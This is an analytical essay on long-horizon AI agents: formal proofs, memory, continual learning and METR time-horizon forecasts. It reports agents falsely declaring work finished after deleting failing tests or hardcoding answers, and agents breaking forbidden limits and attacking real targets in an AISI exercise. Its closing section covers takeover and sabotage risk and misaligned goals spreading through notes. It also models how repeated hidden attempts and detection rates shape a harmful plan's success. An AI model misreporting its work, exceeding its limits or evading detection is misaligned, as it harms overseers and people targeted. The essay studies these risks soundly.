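The attempt that succeeded used Prove2Me, a platform on which agents share a graph of theorem statements (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Each theorem's statement is fixed and kept separate from its proofs. An agent that can't prove a theorem directly can write a proof that relies on smaller, unproved statements. Those statements join the graph, where any other agent can try to prove them. The Lean checker accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the statement on record and leaves no gaps. After a compaction, an agent doesn't have to remember how far the project has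 come, because it can query the graph for unproved statements that are ready to work on.

Putting every statement and proof in its own file also let dozens of agents work in parallel. When many agents edit the same files, their changes interfere, and Lean has to recompile everything that depends on each change.

The run began on August 7, 2026, and took 11 days. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. They produced about six billion tokens. Even if the team had 99 agents, each would have produced about 60 million tokens on average, enough to fill a million-token window about 60 times.

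The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* shows the agents correcting each other. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in the reasoning of another, which checked the point and dropped its planned route. On the fourth, an agent found that a lemma another agent had expected to take days depended on one of the hardest results in the project. The humans wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal, but they occasionally set priorities with messages such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

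Buzzard confirmed the result in *FLT* (2026), on the blog Xena, and told Anthropic that such machine-written proofs are "now robust enough to be built upon". The account of why it worked comes from Anthropic and the group that built Prove2Me, whose leader now works at Anthropic. The successful run also had a new scaffold, so it wasn't a controlled test of the shared graph.

A second project, published in November, shows that the platform was not essential. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of 1,000 agents that produced the proof again in 28.7 hours, with a third of the tokens and a seventh of the length. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work, without Prove2Me or a researcher steering them. One lead agent directed the other 999. The scaffold sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time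 remaining, each encouraging it to keep going, much like the goal reminders that reduced drift in conversations.

The November team also started with part of the planning done. Its instructions contained 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones toward it), the definitions they use, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the first project. Each agent also did much less work, about two million tokens. The run is better evidence about coordinating a large team than about keeping any one agent coherent for a long time.

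### Why a proof is an easy place to stay on course

The Fermat projects show that an agent's loss of coherence can be repaired, at least for work like this. Agents that had failed with one arrangement succeeded with another, on a job that human experts had expected to take years. But formal proof meets all the conditions that checking and voting need. Agents can break it into small pieces, and Lean can check each proof with very little computation, whatever the agent has forgotten. A proved lemma also stays proved, so errors in one branch don't spread to others. And the agents were following a published proof, much as the Hanoi agents were following a given strategy.

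Lean checks only that a proof matches its statement, not whether the statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the statements that AI systems had proved were faithful to the original mathematics. The Fermat team largely escaped this problem because the final statement was one line, and a program confirmed that it matched the one in Lean's standard library of mathematics. A flawed intermediate lemma could waste effort but not make the theorem false.

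The checker can be wrong too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a bug that let the security firm's researchers "prove" the theorem in a few lines. Lean's ordinary evaluator and its faster compiled one gave different results for the same piece of text, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Lean's developers fixed the bug within days. The bug doesn't affect the Anthropic proof, because a proof that relies on the compiled evaluator has to declare an extra assumption, and the Anthropic proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. It also passed two independent checkers.

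Both projects used more than one instance and kept the project's memory in the graph or the database, so the work could have continued if any agent had dropped out. An agent running a business has no such record of what is true, and discarding a failed proof is easier than withdrawing an email or undoing a payment.

### Long runs without a checker

Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, doubts that long unattended coding runs work. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (Gorman, 2026), he argues that many people who report success haven't noticed the failure. An agent declares a task finished when it isn't, sometimes after deleting a failing test or writing the expected answer into the code, and later tasks build on the broken one. Gorman calls this "silent failing" and says it is usually exposed by mutation testing, in which a developer plants faults in a program to see whether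 its tests detect them. His examples are a web browser from Cursor and a C compiler from Anthropic, both of which, he says, didn't work.

He is partly right about the examples. Lin concedes that the browser "fell far short of polished software". The compiler did much better. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents wrote 100,000 lines over nearly 2,000 sessions, for $20,000, and that the compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three kinds of processor. It therefore works in an important sense, though it may still have many faults that building Linux doesn't expose.

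Gorman also writes that nobody has shown reliable long-horizon autonomy, and that there are good reasons to believe nobody ever will with this kind of technology. The Fermat proof is strong evidence against the second claim but weaker evidence against the first, because one success after several failed attempts is little indication of how often further attempts would succeed.

The SQLite project answers the objection better, because its agents had no official tests to satisfy and the finished programs still passed millions of hidden queries. Cursor's staff also read the code for signs of cheating. But the agents had an 835-page manual that specifies the right behaviour in detail, which is a kind of checker because agents can write their own tests from it. Lin adds that Cursor has not yet analysed the published code more deeply by hand.

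Results are worse where the target is less exact. In *From Memory to Guide*, even the agents with the better memory were confirmed to have met little more than a third of the requirements in the longest tasks. METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that models designed for them, and Luna's shop lost $40,000 in a few months. These tests don't separate the effect of lacking a reliable checker from the difficulty of the work. Nobody appears to have done so by giving the same agents the same long task with and without a reliable way to check their progress.

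## Is the limit a temporary gap or a lasting bound?

Agents still do worst on long jobs that nobody can easily check, and people disagree about whether that will last. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "bound", which can mean three things. A bound can be impossible to pass with any design. It can be possible to pass but seldom worth the expense. Or it can hold only for today's designs, in which a model's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay fixed while the agent works.

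People who expect a lasting bound argue that agents don't learn from a long job as people do, and that k, which describes how the chance of failure changes with task length, has stayed flat from one model generation to the next. They also argue that an agent with a finite context must discard some information, that long tasks give developers little to train on, and that for many real goals there is no quick way to check success.

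People who expect the gap to close reply that each generation has failed less often at every task length, and that newer models resist drift and repeated compaction better. Files remove any fixed limit on what an agent can store, and companies that sell agents have strong commercial reasons to keep them coherent for longer.

### Learning on the job

Continual learning means that a system keeps improving from its own experience after its developer has finished training it. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued in June 2025 that its absence is a main reason language models can't replace most office workers. He compared their situation to a saxophone class in which each student plays until the first mistake and then leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next student, who has never held the instrument and can't learn to play it from notes alone,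 however good they are.

Patel's own experience with models is less bleak than the analogy. When Patel drafted an essay with one, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, but they became good after Patel rewrote those paragraphs. The model had learned something, but lost it when the session ended. Claude Code would also undo a hard-won optimization after a compaction because the summary left out the reason for it.

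So the argument is mostly about what an agent can pass from one context to the next as text. Nearly everything the invoicing agent needs to remember can be written in a file, but a video editor's sense of what an audience enjoys is much harder to write down.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that users of Claude Code seldom complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company, because it can learn what it needs by reading the code. Patel replied that a codebase is an external memory, and that few other jobs have one. Amodei also said that a million tokens can hold days of human learning. That is plausible for text, but Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* calculates that a million tokens of screenshots cover at most half an hour of computer work.

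Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, give a mathematical version of the case against notes. They compare an agent that stores worked examples and looks them up with one that trains its weights on the same examples. Suppose a law firm has 100 standard clauses and its own convention for how any two of them interact, which makes 4,950 pairs. An agent with fixed weights gets the stored pairs right and works out the others with accuracy a. To reach an overall accuracy of T, it must store at least

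4,950 × (T − a) / (1 − a)

examples. If a is 60% and the target is 90%, it needs 3,713, or three-quarters of all the pairs. If the convention follows a simple rule, an agent that trains its weights could need far fewer.

The result depends on *a*. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that if the model can infer the convention from a few examples, *a* reaches the target and the disadvantage disappears. Their theorem therefore limits models that reason poorly about unfamiliar conventions, and better models can overcome this limit.

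Notes seem to work better with stronger models. *MemoryTax* (2026) reports that the memory system Mem0 helped GPT-4o mini answer questions about a long conversation but didn't help GPT-6 Luna or Claude Opus 5.5. An agent running Opus 5.5 answered every valid question. The study covered only one conversation, with one run per condition. Training helps too. In *MEMENTO* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model to write better compaction notes raised its accuracy on questions about whole books from 36.9% to 67.8%.

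Notes can also distract agents. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes Kimi K2.5 repeatedly bringing up an irrelevant note, while Claude ignored it. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) points out that self-improving agents have mostly shown gains on a single, unchanging benchmark. In ordinary use, a change an agent makes for one task affects every later task.

An agent can also accumulate more lessons than fit in its context window. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), the lessons from 101 failures came to about 362,000 tokens, but the model's window held only 262,144. The agent instead stored them in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that it can load when they are relevant.

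### Could models learn into their weights?

Adapters are one way around fixed weights. Patel's 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast piece *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes another, on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, the developer trains the model to make the same predictions without the session's text as it made with it. This moves what the model learned into its weights and doesn't require anyone to score the outcome.

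The obstacle is that weight updates need a lot of data. Patel notes that every online learner shipped so far learns the same thing from a huge number of users. Cursor's code-completion model, for example, learns from more than 400 million requests a day. One user's week of work produces far less data. Training on new material can also overwrite old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

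Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He is unenthusiastic about language models, which he says represent about a quarter of intelligence. His company, Oak Lab, intends to build agents that learn continually, so he has a stake in the answer. Amodei, who also has a stake, said in February 2026 that he saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

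Even the more pessimistic forecasters expect a solution. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave even odds of this by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the gap was a matter of degree. AI models are worse than people at judging whether their own work went well, and they learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both.

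In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added that AI companies are paying to build skills such as using a web browser or Excel into their models, which would be pointless if a humanlike learner were close. This is not very strong evidence about when such a learner will arrive, since a company unsure of the timing would build in these skills while also pursuing the breakthrough.

Developers also keep weights fixed partly by choice. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that users could easily make a model racist if it updated on all their feedback. The lack of continual learning is therefore a feature of current designs that some developers may have reasons to keep.

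### Does a finite context make long work impossible?

Any context window is too small for a long enough run. But this limits what the model can read at once, and Tirmazi and colleagues stress that the agent itself can store everything it has gathered.

Finite working memory doesn't by itself make long tasks impossible. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and reads one square of its tape at a time, yet with enough tape it can carry out any computation that a computer can, because it writes down what it can't hold internally. An agent can still write down the wrong thing or fail to look up the right one, and these errors vary from model to model.

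Keeping everything in the context instead is possible but expensive. According to Patel, Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, needs 320 kilobytes of memory for every token in its context. On the podcast with Amodei, Patel guessed that six months of human learning might take 10 to 100 million tokens. At that rate, 100 million tokens would take about 32 terabytes of fast memory for one agent. Newer designs store context more compactly, and Amodei considers longer contexts an engineering problem, but cost still sets a limit that engineers have to keep raising.

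### Does a flat k set a ceiling?

Hamilton (2026) estimated k from METR's data and found no correlation with model size. A 2026 forecast based on this finding assumes that k is a property of the architecture and will stay near 0.7 until models can learn on the job. It also assumes that the time horizon was 5 hours in February 2026 and doubles every seven months. On those assumptions, an agent would not have a 50% chance of finishing a month's work (160 human working hours) until January 2029.

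This delays agents' success on long tasks but doesn't set a lasting limit on task length. In the Weibull formula, a longer horizon raises the chance of success at every task length, whatever the value of k. At k = 0.7, an agent has a 16% chance of completing a task four times as long as its horizon. That chance rises to 50% once its horizon matches the task's length, and continues to rise as the horizon grows further.

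The schedule is also out of date. It put the horizon at 10 hours in September 2026, but METR estimated 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview in May. Going from 16 hours to 160, about a working month, takes 3.3 doublings. That is about 14 months at METR's growth rate since 2023, or about 10 months at its rate since 2024, so agents would have even odds of completing month-long tasks in 2027. This extrapolation is rough because METR can't measure such long horizons reliably and growth could slow. *METR Time Horizons*, which estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets.

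If agents acquired a human k and nothing else changed, they would succeed more often at tasks longer than their horizon but less often at shorter ones. To finish a task 90% of the time, an agent with k = 0.7 needs a horizon about 15 times as long as the task, while an agent with the human k of 0.37 needs one about 160 times as long.

The estimates of k are weak evidence. The Weibull curve fitted better for seven of the language models Hamilton analysed, and METR's logistic curve fitted better for the other seven. Hamilton warned against reading too much into the flat trend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that the results depend more on how analysts model the data as AI models solve more of METR's tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%.

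The human k is also uncertain. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR plays down its human baselines because participants had little incentive to finish long tasks. Weak incentives would make people look worse on long tasks than they are, while pooling people of different ability makes their curve look flatter. These errors bias k in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

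### Would a team of fresh agents do worse?

The same argument implies that splitting a plan among fresh agents is worse than letting one agent retry. If k is below 1, failure is most likely at the start of a task, so each fresh agent begins again when the risk is highest.

With a horizon of 40 hours and k = 0.7, one agent finishes a 160-hour plan 16% of the time. If ten agents split the plan into 16-hour parts, each succeeds 69% of the time, but all ten succeed only 2.6% of the time. If one agent makes ten independent attempts at the whole plan, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

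But METR's curve compares different tasks rather than recording what happens inside a run. A 69% success rate on 16-hour tasks could mean that the agent has a 69% chance on each task, or that it always succeeds on 69% of them and always fails the rest.

In the suite from the earlier example, half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of ten hours. The agent's hazard on any one task does not fall as it works, although the hazard for the whole suite does. The table compares three ways of doing a ten-hour job drawn from this suite. The middle column multiplies the suite's average success rates, as the argument does. The last column calculates success rates for easy and hard jobs separately, then averages them.

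| Way of doing a ten-hour job | Estimate from suite averages | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one attempt | 25% | 25% |
| Ten fresh agents, one hour each | 4% | 25% |
| One agent, ten attempts | 94% | 50% |

Splitting a job into ten pieces changes nothing, because the pieces are all hard if the job is hard and all easy if it is easy. Averaging over easy and hard jobs first makes every job look like a random mixture of pieces, which almost always includes a hard one. Retrying also helps less than it seems to, because ten attempts almost always produce a success on an easy job but almost never on a hard one. METR's data on GPT-5, which failed the same tasks on every attempt, look much more like this than like independent attempts.

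Checking each piece reverses the conclusion even with the argument's own numbers. If someone can tell whether each 16-hour piece is right and send back the wrong ones, each piece takes about 1.4 attempts, so the whole plan takes about 230 hours. A single agent whose work nobody checks until the end needs about six attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours.

Splitting a plan would do harm if the agent became less likely to make errors as it learned the task and the handover lost what it had learned. That may happen on some jobs. METR's data can't show whether it does, but the experiments that followed runs step by step mostly found that error rates rose or stayed level. Some plans are also hard to split, and coordinating the pieces takes work, as Cursor found when its agents made tens of thousands of conflicting changes.

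### Little to train on, and nothing to check

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts with known outcomes. In 1,000 hours of agent work, a developer can score 6,000 ten-minute tasks but only 100 ten-hour ones. A single pass or fail at the end of ten hours also gives little information about which of several hundred actions was the mistake.

Patel argues in a 2026 essay that developers need tasks they can both score and repeat. A thousand agents can each try to fix the same bug in an identical copy of a program, but Amazon would detect and block them if they all tried the same checkout on its site. Developers can build copies of Amazon and Gmail, but nobody can rerun an election, a lawsuit or the first five years of a company a thousand times.

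How much this matters depends on whether skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones. Amodei said that a model may get worse if its developer trains it on short contexts and then offers longer ones, and Patel took this as a hint that the skills don't carry over well. *MEMENTO* offers a small piece of evidence that skills can carry over, since its model trained only on compaction but could then use two other ways of managing its context without further practice.

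Self-distillation would ease the shortage, since it gives a training signal for every token instead of one per run. Patel also imagines a model that builds a simulation of its own workplace and practises in it. That could work for a spreadsheet, but a simulated shop would have to predict customers' behaviour accurately, which is most of what makes running a shop hard.

Checking takes a lot of time after training too. Suppose a person can review a job in a fifth of the time it would take to do it. With a horizon of 20 hours and k = 0.7, an agent succeeds on an 80-hour job 16% of the time. Each success then takes about six attempts and 100 hours of review, so the person could do the job faster. With a horizon of 40 hours, each success takes about three attempts and 49 hours of review, which is less than the 80 hours the person would need. The limit in this example comes from review time, and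 longer horizons relax it.

The lack of quick checks on long plans is the argument for a lasting bound that is hardest to answer, because even a more capable model would have to wait for the results. No model can find out in a week whether a five-year strategy was right. People face the same delay and still pursue five-year strategies.

### How people and organisations stay on course

People also forget instructions, drift from their goals and build on their own mistakes. Organisations still finish projects that last for years by relying on minutes, plans, deadlines, reviews and colleagues who object.

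Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, gave an agent many of the same aids. Over ten days, it reproduced a published reinforcement learning result, using about 40 experiments and more than 400 short worker sessions. The lead agent lost its context 47 times and each time resumed from files. These files had strict length limits, and the agent rewrote them to describe the project's current state instead of adding to them. A person checked in once a day and received about two dozen questions in all.

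A separate reviewer that had never seen the conversation read the plan and the evidence before any major expense or claim. Seven of its 30 reviews found critical problems. One showed that an agent could pass a planned test without solving the task.

The agent also learned from a mistake, much as an organisation might. A worker assigned to watch a running job stopped too early, which risked leaving expensive machines idle. The lead agent added a rule to every worker's instructions. When the problem recurred, the rule became a software guard that prevented such workers from stopping, and the problem ended. Nijkamp and colleagues call this "accumulation, not learning", because the model's weights did not change. They also describe the campaign as an existence proof and not a benchmark, and it had the advantages of a verifiable outcome and a person who answered questions.

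Agents therefore already have written records, handovers, fresh reviewers and someone to ask. They lack at least three things that organisations rely on.

Human staff get better at their work. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that physics novices group problems by surface features, such as inclined planes, while experts group them by principles, such as the conservation of energy. An agent with better notes still starts each context with no more expertise than before, though it is often very capable.

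Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so a reviewer built on the same model will miss some errors that a human colleague would notice. Using several models helps only partly, because different models can make the same mistake, as they did when they misread delivery dates in Vending-Bench.

Finally, organisations face correction they didn't arrange, from customers, auditors and courts. An agent gets this only where people put it in contact with the outside world and make sure complaints reach it.

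The comparison with organisations shows that a system with forgetful parts can sustain long work if it is structured well enough, which is strong evidence against an insurmountable bound. It doesn't show that agents will match organisations soon. It is also unclear how reliable organisations are, since many of their long projects fail and METR's human data cover tasks that take hours, not years.

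### What would change a fair reader's mind?

The evidence supports two limits on long agent runs. Coherence is expensive to maintain, mainly on work that is hard to check, and today's designs can't turn a long job into lasting skill. The evidence doesn't show that either limit is impossible to overcome. How long each will last is an empirical question that several observations would help to answer.

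The case for a lasting bound would be stronger if current models with files and checks did worse on late steps of a run than on equally hard early ones, and if that difference stayed the same over several model generations. A widening performance gap between tasks that a program can score and tasks that call for judgment would also support it, and METR's November update already points that way. If that gap kept widening for years while developers spent heavily on tasks that call for judgment, the lack of a quick check would look like the real limit. Repeated failures by well-funded companies to update a model's weights from one user's work without damaging its other skills would also support a lasting bound.

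The clearest evidence for a temporary gap would be an agent that runs an open-ended business and does better in its sixth month than in its first, without anyone restoring its memory or goals. Further evidence would be training on hour-long tasks that improves results on week-long tasks the model had never practised. Nijkamp and colleagues sensibly propose testing whether learning into the weights preserves more of a long project across resets than simply writing things down does. Patel expects companies to release a flawed early version long before a complete one, so this evidence should arrive gradually.

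Another estimate of k from METR's current task suite should not change anyone's view much, because Hamilton calculates that distinguishing the Weibull curve from the logistic one on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 tasks, and METR has 228.

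## What would the limit mean for a dangerous plan pursued by one instance?

If long runs go wrong most often where nobody can check the work, a plan an agent has to hide should be among the hardest to finish, because it has no test suite and no colleague can point out its mistakes. Several researchers and AI companies find this somewhat reassuring.

### Who relies on the limit?

Menon et al. and Arike et al. both link the danger of deception to how long an agent can hold a goal, but they do so only in their introductions, and neither team tested the link. Arike et al., who cite the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2023 work to support the link, say they studied unintentional drift, not deliberate deception. Menon et al. also see a drawback to making agents steadier, because an agent that resists drift may also resist correction by people.

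Evaluators who judge whether a model is dangerous rely on the limit more heavily. In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes and projected an upper bound of about 13 hours for OpenAI's models by April 2026. METR reasoned that even an agent at that upper bound would probably fail most tasks that take an expert more than 20 hours. In its view, an agent would need to be more reliable than that to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive independently while people tried to shut it down. METR concluded that the risk of an AI takeover from OpenAI's agents over the next six months was very low.

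That argument applied only for a limited time. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was above the bound METR had projected for April, though the comparison is loose because the model came from another company and the estimate was very uncertain. METR also acknowledged that AI systems might contribute to a takeover by sabotaging work inside AI companies, which its argument did not cover.

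Anthropic has cited its models' limited reliability both as a reason to think they are safe and as a reason to trust its safety tests. In a 2025 report on sabotage risk, Anthropic was moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no "consistent, coherent dangerous goals" and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* lists limited reliability on complex tasks among the reasons to think that the model could not undermine the company's own safety tests. If this limit went away, both arguments would weaken.

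An agent without a dangerous goal may still be able to sustain the pursuit of one. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had no coherent dangerous goals, but had seen it willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. Such an agent could do harm without secretly planning to.

Others treat long-range planning as one of several conditions for losing control of AI. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarizes the report as saying that people could lose control of AI systems that learn to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that current capabilities are insufficient for such a loss of control, though evidence of the component abilities is growing.

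In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and warned against reading too much into weak evidence. They called loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence, not the size of the risk. The main theoretical argument for loss of control is that an agent with almost any long-term goal has reasons to gather resources and resist interference. Tests on weaker systems can't refute this argument, because the behavior may appear only in more capable ones.

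### Where does the unwanted goal reside?

The protection from a loss of coherence depends on what carries the goal from one context to the next. Training may have put the goal in the model's weights, a person may have written it in the prompt, or it may have formed while the agent worked.

Suppose training has left a model with a preference for staying in operation. Every new context starts with that preference, even if the summary carried into it doesn't mention it. But compaction can erase the agent's record of how it has acted on the preference, such as which steps it has taken and what it has told people, so the agent could lose track of its plan while keeping the same aim.

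The drift experiments tested whether agents would keep following an instruction when faced with competing arguments, and agents strayed most easily toward values they already held. If a model's own values were dangerous, the same drift would move it toward them. This is an extrapolation, because none of the experiments used a model trained to have a dangerous goal.

A goal learned in training may also appear only in some situations. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests that a model is unlikely to scheme consistently across all contexts just after training. That gives the reassurance some support, but the post also argues that a goal could later spread between contexts while the model is in use.

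Among goals that don't depend on training, a goal in the system prompt is the most durable, because the scaffold sends the prompt with every call. Such a goal might be dangerous because the person who wrote it wants something harmful, or because they worded a harmless request badly. Newer models mostly held to this kind of goal under pressure, so the claim that agents can't stay on course is mostly out of date for goals that people supply. Agents do still make mistakes in carrying them out.

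A goal that forms during a run survives a compaction only if it gets into the summary or the notes, so loss of coherence should offer the most protection against goals of this kind. There is at least one apparent exception. According to the LessWrong post *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals*, an agent's misaligned goals persisted through several compactions in a security test at UK AISI, possibly because the summaries passed on false assumptions. The post lists as an open question how many compactions such a goal can survive.

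In the compaction studies, summaries usually kept what the agent needed to continue its current work, so an aim that an agent is actively pursuing should survive about as well as its assigned task. An idea it considered once and never acted on would probably disappear. Nobody has tested this directly, since those studies tracked the users' tasks and rules, not the agent's own goals.

### An unreliable agent can still do harm

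Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of carrying a harmful plan through in any one attempt. If it fails, nothing happens and nobody notices, so it can try again. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance of success in each. With p = 0.02, 35 attempts give about even odds, and 200 attempts give a 98% chance. An agent that fails 49 times in 50 is then almost certain to succeed eventually.

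Now suppose that each failure has a chance d of exposing the plan, after which people stop all further attempts. The chance of success within n attempts becomes

p × (1 − q^n) / (1 − q)

where q = (1 − p)(1 − d) is the chance that an attempt fails without exposing anything. If every failure exposes the plan, d is 1, and only the first attempt counts. The table gives the chance of success within 200 attempts for this agent and for one that is ten times as reliable.

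| Chance that a failure exposes the plan | Agent with a 2% chance per attempt | Agent with a 20% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 67% | 96% |
| 10% | 17% | 71% |
| 50% | 4% | 33% |
| 100% | 2% | 20% |

In the top row, making the agent ten times as reliable barely changes the plan's chance of success, because the plan would succeed anyway. In the bottom row, it makes success ten times as likely. Unreliability therefore protects people best when they would notice a failure and act on it, and it does little to make up for not noticing.

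The example assumes that each attempt is independent, but an agent that fails because the plan is beyond its abilities may do no better in 200 attempts than in one. Incoherence also affects exposure, because an agent that loops or forgets what it has told people is more likely to attract attention, which moves it down the table.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise at the institute in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in what must have been 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity between July 25 and 28. The serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

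The activity continued despite failure until security staff noticed unusual network traffic on the morning of July 28. The team then shut everything down within an hour. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Later agents also benefited from finding and reusing what an earlier one had left behind, so the attempts were not independent.

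The agents were trying to complete the exercise AISI had set them and had no hidden goal. Trouble was more likely because they had open internet access, AISI had switched off the filters that normally block misuse, and some of the instructions wrongly implied that no legitimate solution existed. AISI can't say how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* quotes the International AI Safety Report 2026, which describes agents that lose track of the state of an operation and fail to recover from simple errors. The July attempts failed, which fits that description, but the agent kept working toward the same goal for days, which fits it less well.

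### The limits can disappear before the task does

Summaries lose prohibitions much more often than requirements. An agent late in a long run may therefore be nearly as capable as it was at the start, with the same task but fewer rules. So loss of coherence does not necessarily make an agent less dangerous as a run gets longer.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated office and computing jobs, such as sorting a mailbox or managing a software release. The researchers varied whether the agent was under time pressure, whether its context still contained the limits on what it could do, and whether a forbidden action was available. Every task was legitimate, and the agent could always finish it in a permitted way.

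Agents rarely broke the limits unless the limits were missing from the context and the forbidden action was available. When both were true, they broke the limits in 55% of runs in the first six types of job and 62% in ten others. Restoring the limits in those ten reduced violations to zero, although the forbidden action was still available. In a separate comparison of 100 runs per condition, agents never broke a limit when the summary included it, but broke one in 87 runs when the summary left it out.

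The 87% overstates what ordinary compaction would do, because Ying and colleagues deliberately removed the limits, which a real summary might keep. We would also expect an agent to break a rule it can't see. The zero is more useful, because it shows that these agents stayed within their limits as long as they could see them, and that the harm they caused did not require a bad goal.

Agents may become less likely to obey prohibitions even without a compaction. *Governance Decay* (2026), which studies how summaries delete safety rules, cites work by Gamage that found agents obeyed instructions about what not to do less often as a conversation got longer. Gamage attributes this to attention spreading over more text. Pinning might help less with this problem than with deleted rules.

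Rules trained into a model's weights are present in every new context, just as a trained-in goal would be. A model's general reluctance to harm people should therefore last longer than a user's instruction to leave one folder alone, but it may not be enough to prevent harm. AISI had not told its agents to avoid targeting real people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

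### Is a plan passed on through notes still one instance's plan?

If an instance continues through compactions, as assumed here, an agent that resumes from a summary is still pursuing its own plan. On this assumption, one instance can already carry out very long tasks, as in the ten-day reinforcement learning project.

If each fresh context counts as a new instance, then by definition no single instance can pursue a plan that outlasts its context. That offers little protection, because the next instance can read the notes and continue the plan. A plan finished by several instances can do as much harm as one finished by a single instance.

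Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether a harmful goal could pass from one agent to another through the first agent's notes. The first agent had the goal but no way to act on it. A later agent, with ordinary instructions and an unrelated task, inherited those notes. Across 11 models, the later agent carried out the harmful action in 58% of runs. The rate was 18% when the first agent's instructions described its values but not the goal. Some goals lasted through 100 sessions of unrelated work.

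Das and colleagues created the misalignment by prompting, since current models don't generally pursue misaligned goals. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often such goals would arise. The scenarios also gave the later agent an opportunity to act. But that agent had no bad goal of its own and no memory of the first agent's reasons, so the aim survived only in the notes. This suggests that an agent with poor coherence can contribute to a coherent plan if its notes are good enough.

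Passing on a plan also gives each successor a chance to reject it. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), frontier models took over sessions in which a weaker model had already cheated, endorsed misconduct or written a false record. They had to check the work, repair it and report honestly. They passed 81% of these tasks, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. In many cases the new model saw the cheat and called it wrong but left it in place. A plan that needed ten successors to go along with something wrong would probably fail if each had a fair chance of refusing and the refusals were independent. Independence is doubtful when the successors are copies of one model.

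Drift can also make a safe agent dangerous. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) propose the "Alignment Drift Hypothesis", that a well-behaved system will generally become misaligned after enough successive changes, even if its developers keep only the changes that look safe on unreliable tests. They don't think this always holds, but they give the example of an agent whose long-term memory gradually changes how it behaves. Redwood Research similarly argues that checking a model at the end of training can't rule out a goal that appears well into its use, and adds that spread through shared memory could make a model scheme consistently when it would otherwise do so only in some contexts.

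Notes have a safety advantage because people can read them. A goal written in a summary or memory file is much easier to find than one in the weights. But reading every channel between agents would take a lot of work, and readers can miss things. When Das and colleagues had an AI model audit each memory before storing it, the share of runs in which the harmful goal was carried out fell from 71% to 34%.
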